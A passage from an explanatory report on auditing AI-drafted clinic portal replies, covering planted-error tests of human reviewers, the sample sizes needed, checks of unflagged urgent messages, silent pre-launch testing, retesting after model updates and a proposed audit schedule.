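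Emergency visits are just as hard to interpret. If a nurse correctly tells Ellen to go to hospital about her calf, her visit is a success. Visits by patients whom the clinic had told to wait are the worrying ones, so auditors could start with emergency visits in the week after a reply and check what advice the patient was given. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* describes a similar method for primary care. Researchers selected 886 records because the patient had an unexpected hospital stay or return visit, and another 414 with no such sign. The second group let them look for errors that didn't lead to a recorded visit.

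Auditors also disagree with each other. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* is a plan for auditing English hospital admissions in which two reviewers read 800 of the 4,000 records to measure how often they agree. A clinic could likewise have two auditors read a fifth of its sample. It should give auditors the full chart.

### Planting known errors

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should adopt "explicit tests of reviewing power" instead of treating the presence of a human reviewer as proof of control. Airports already run such tests on baggage screeners. Software adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener responds.

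The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets rules for testing airport screeners with planted images. Screeners get no warning, but afterwards they see a message about whether they caught the image. The airport can adjust how often the images appear, and the system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted images of threats on average. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged about a third unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners probably catch less than 88% of real threats. A clinic would have the same problem if it planted only obvious errors, such as wrong names and absurd doses, so it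 should plant copies of errors its own reviewers once missed.

#### Results from health care

In the closest medical example, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a Boston hospital over nine months. They gave each case a fictitious name and number and kept it out of the official reports. All 14 radiologists had consented to the study, but none reported recognising a planted case.

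The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers (30%) in the clinic, where only about 1% of cases showed cancer, even with the planted ones included. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. The settings differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues think the rarity of cancer in the clinic explains much of the gap. If the same is true of drafts, a test in which half the drafts are faulty will overstate how well reviewers catch faulty drafts at work.

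Planted errors have also exposed weak checks in radiotherapy. For *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly inserted faulty treatment plans into weekly meetings where doctors review each other's work. The doctors detected 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems.

An average like this can hide large differences between kinds of error. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five physicists to check 20 automated plans, five of them with deliberate mistakes. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and raised no false alarms about correct ones. Two physicists missed every wrong safety margin around the tumour, while the other three caught them all but also objected to many correct margins, with specificities of 13%, 31% and 63%. A clinic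 should therefore report sensitivity and false alarms separately for wrong names, chart conflicts, missed urgency and missing safety-net advice.

#### How a clinic could do it

No study described here has planted errors in a live portal inbox. A clinic could adapt the method as follows:

1. Create invented patients in the record system, with medication lists, past notes and phone numbers that reach the audit team.
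2. Write a realistic message and a draft for each. Put one known error in half of the drafts and leave the other half sound, so that a reviewer who recognises an invented patient still doesn't know whether the draft is faulty.
3. Add a few to the queue each day, and pause when real urgent messages are waiting.
4. Block any reply, prescription or referral for an invented patient before it leaves the system.
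5. Check whether the reviewer's reply still contains the error, then tell the reviewer the result.

The clinic could instead add errors to drafts for real patients, which would be more realistic. But if the block on sending those drafts failed, a patient would receive harmful advice, and even if it worked, the patient would wait longer for the real reply.

The score should depend on what the reviewer sends. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a radiation therapist pointed out every planted error aloud but was distracted by the surroundings and approved all the scans. The clinic should also count used and discarded drafts separately, because a nurse who discards four drafts in five for being too long would otherwise seem to catch at least 80% of the errors.

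If the clinic plants 50 drafts with one kind of error and reviewers catch 35, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% range of about 56% to 81%. If it plants ten and they catch seven, the range is 40% to 89%. Ten or so planted drafts per nurse can't fairly identify the weakest nurse, although they can show that the whole team misses one kind of error. A clinic would do better to start by changing the workload or the review screen than by retraining and retesting individual nurses, as airports often do with screeners who score too low.

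### How many cases are enough

Auditors may check hundreds of replies and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases checked, no harmful error found | Highest error rate still plausible (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
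| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Few clinics could show by audit alone that harmful errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000, because checking 30,000 cases at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

These limits also assume that the auditor notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no events" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an auditor catches only half of the harmful errors, the limit after 250 cases with no harmful errors found is 2.4%.

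Small samples make pass marks unreliable too. Four disagreements in 250 decisions would pass a 98% agreement gate like Legion's in Utah, yet the true disagreement rate could be about 4%. An AI with an unacceptable true rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight, while one with an acceptable rate of 1.5% would fail about a third of the time.

### Why the unflagged messages matter

On the 1,000-message day described earlier, a model flagged 116 messages, 18 of them urgent, and missed two urgent ones among the other 884. Auditors who checked only the flagged messages would find that 16% were urgent. They would find the same percentage if the model had missed 20 urgent messages instead of two, so this kind of audit can't reveal under-triage.

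The clinic also has to read many unflagged messages. A random sample of 300 would contain no urgent message about half the time. If it does, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of unflagged messages could still be urgent, or about nine a day, and the model's sensitivity could be as low as 67%. If auditors read 3,000 unflagged messages and found seven urgent ones, they could estimate the sensitivity at between about 81% and 96%.

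Auditors can save time by reading a larger share of the messages that scored just below the threshold or came before an emergency visit, then weighting the results to represent the whole queue. They still need to read some messages chosen at random, because a dangerous message can get a very low score. EU aviation rules include a similar precaution, requiring newer walk-through metal detectors to be able to flag a set percentage of people who didn't trigger the alarm.

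### Estimating the errors that remain

The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 drafts, clinicians use 200. Four of those (2%) contain a harmful error, and reviewers catch half, so two harmful replies reach patients:

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 2

The 2% figure may be too low for a clinic that mainly answers symptom questions. At the roughly 7% rate from the Boston simulation with cancer patients, about seven harmful replies would get through.

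Each row of the table differs in only one thing. For the row on symptom messages, suppose that 50 of the 200 used drafts answer messages that mention a symptom, and that these 50 contain three of the four harmful errors.

| Change | Harmful replies sent |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Reviewers catch 60% | 1.6 |
| An automatic checker finds 40% of the errors reviewers miss, and staff fix them | 1.2 |
| Reviewers catch 75% | 1 |
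| Half as many used drafts contain a harmful error | 1 |
| The AI writes no drafts for messages with a symptom | 0.5, plus any errors in the replies clinicians write instead |
| Clinicians use twice as many drafts | 4 |

Withholding drafts for symptom messages helps most, provided clinicians write safe replies without them. With drafts, 1.5 of those 50 replies (3%) are harmful after review. If more than 3% of the clinicians' own replies were harmful, withholding drafts would make patients less safe. A clinic can only find out by also auditing replies written without AI. Managers may welcome rising use, shown in the last row, as a sign of success, even though it doubles the harm if drafts and reviewers stay the same.

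Planted errors make it much easier to test whether a change has worked. Suppose a new checklist raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 50% to 75%. Harmful errors would fall from 1% to 0.5% of sent replies that began as drafts. To have a good chance of detecting that drop, auditors would need to read about 4,700 of these replies from before the change and as many from after it. With planted errors, the clinic would need only about 55 faulty drafts that reviewers used in each period. If reviewers use one draft in five, the clinic would need to plant about 275 faulty drafts per period.

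### Testing before launch

A clinic can find some faults before any patient is involved. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system built at Johns Hopkins that is separate from the live record. It ran GPT-4.1 on 6,941 real messages from 497 patients, and staff could compare different instructions for sorting messages, flagging urgent ones and drafting replies. The system records which instructions produced each result.

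In the tests, some drafts were long and generic and didn't address the patient's concern. Others treated a message as written by a relative when the patient had only mentioned one. Clinicians who tried the system also wanted to see more of the patient's history, since it is hard to judge a reply without it. Gleason and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, which would have required clinicians to label the messages. They estimate that the AI costs at most about 4.4 cents a message, so running it on 3,000 messages would cost about $130. Labelling those messages would cost more, since it would take clinicians 150 hours if each message took three minutes.

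The next step is to run the AI silently on new messages while staff work as usual. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a test of this kind in the UK's National Health Service, in which researchers hid the AI's output from clinicians. In an inbox, hiding the drafts would also keep them from influencing clinicians' replies, making those replies a better comparison for the drafts. But a silent test can't show how reviewers will behave once they see the drafts. The clinic also needs to decide beforehand what happens if the hidden system flags a possible stroke in an unopened message, because leaving that message unread to protect the test would be hard to justify.

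### Testing again after an update

An audit's results describe the version of the AI that the clinic tested. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that a new version can be more accurate on average and still fail on questions the old one answered correctly. The model's stated confidence didn't reliably identify those failures. Behaviour may also change without an announced update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which used a small set of coding tasks, reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next.

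*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures. Staff rerun the set whenever the model, its instructions, its retrieval method or its main source documents change. For a clinic, the set should include Ellen's message and at least one indirect example for each hard stop, such as a message that mentions a late period for the pregnancy hard stop.

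Suppose the set has 1,000 messages, 100 of them urgent. The old version missed ten urgent messages and the new one misses eight, so sensitivity has risen from 90% to 92%. The new version catches seven of those ten, but it also misses five that the old one caught. If all five came from pregnant patients, the update could be dangerous despite the higher overall sensitivity.

*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. If 30 non-urgent messages also changed category, the share would be 4.2% (42 of 1,000), and staff would read those 42. This measure doesn't detect changes in wording. A draft that lost its safety-net advice would still count as a draft, so clinicians also have to score the text. *RADE* recommends adding fresh cases each time, because a fixed set won't include new kinds of message.

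### Reporting incidents

If Ellen ended up in hospital with a clot, the clinic would need to reconstruct what happened, so it should keep the original draft, the reply the nurse sent, the AI version and the parts of the chart the AI received. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses radiology as an example and includes tools for replaying cases and staff with the authority to suspend the AI. One missed clot would barely change a monthly average, and the framework also warns that combined statistics can hide clinically important errors.

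Incident reports can reveal a fault but not how common it is, because staff and patients report only what they notice. Drug regulators have the same problem, and their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. After a serious report, the clinic should search for similar messages and audit the replies to them too.

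### An audit schedule

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health organisations oversee AI, found little direct evidence of how they monitor, change and retire it in practice. The schedule below is therefore a proposal. It assumes a clinic with 25 reviewers and 1,000 drafts a day, of which reviewers use about 200.

| When | What the clinic does | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
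| Before launch | Tests the AI on stored messages, at least 100 of them urgent, then runs it silently for a month | Any missed hard stop, or a kind of urgent message it often misses |
| Every day | Sends a test message through each hard stop, checks the longest wait, and plants 10 faulty and 10 sound drafts | Any missed hard stop, or an urgent message waiting beyond the clinic's limit |
| Every week | Reads incident reports and checks emergency visits that followed a reply | Any patient whom the clinic wrongly told to wait |
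| Every month | Audits 250 sent replies that began as drafts, 100 written without drafts and 250 unflagged messages, with two auditors reading a fifth of them | Six or more harmful errors in the 250 replies from drafts, which has about a 4% chance if the true rate is 1% |
| Every six months | Calculates sensitivity for each kind of planted error and combines the monthly results by patient group | A kind of error that reviewers usually miss, or a group with more missed urgent messages |
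| After any change to the AI, its instructions or the records it receives | Reruns the fixed test set, adds new messages and reads every changed outcome | Any urgent message that only the new version misses |
| After serious harm | Suspends the AI for that kind of message, replays the case and audits similar replies | The AI stays off until a corrected version passes the tests |
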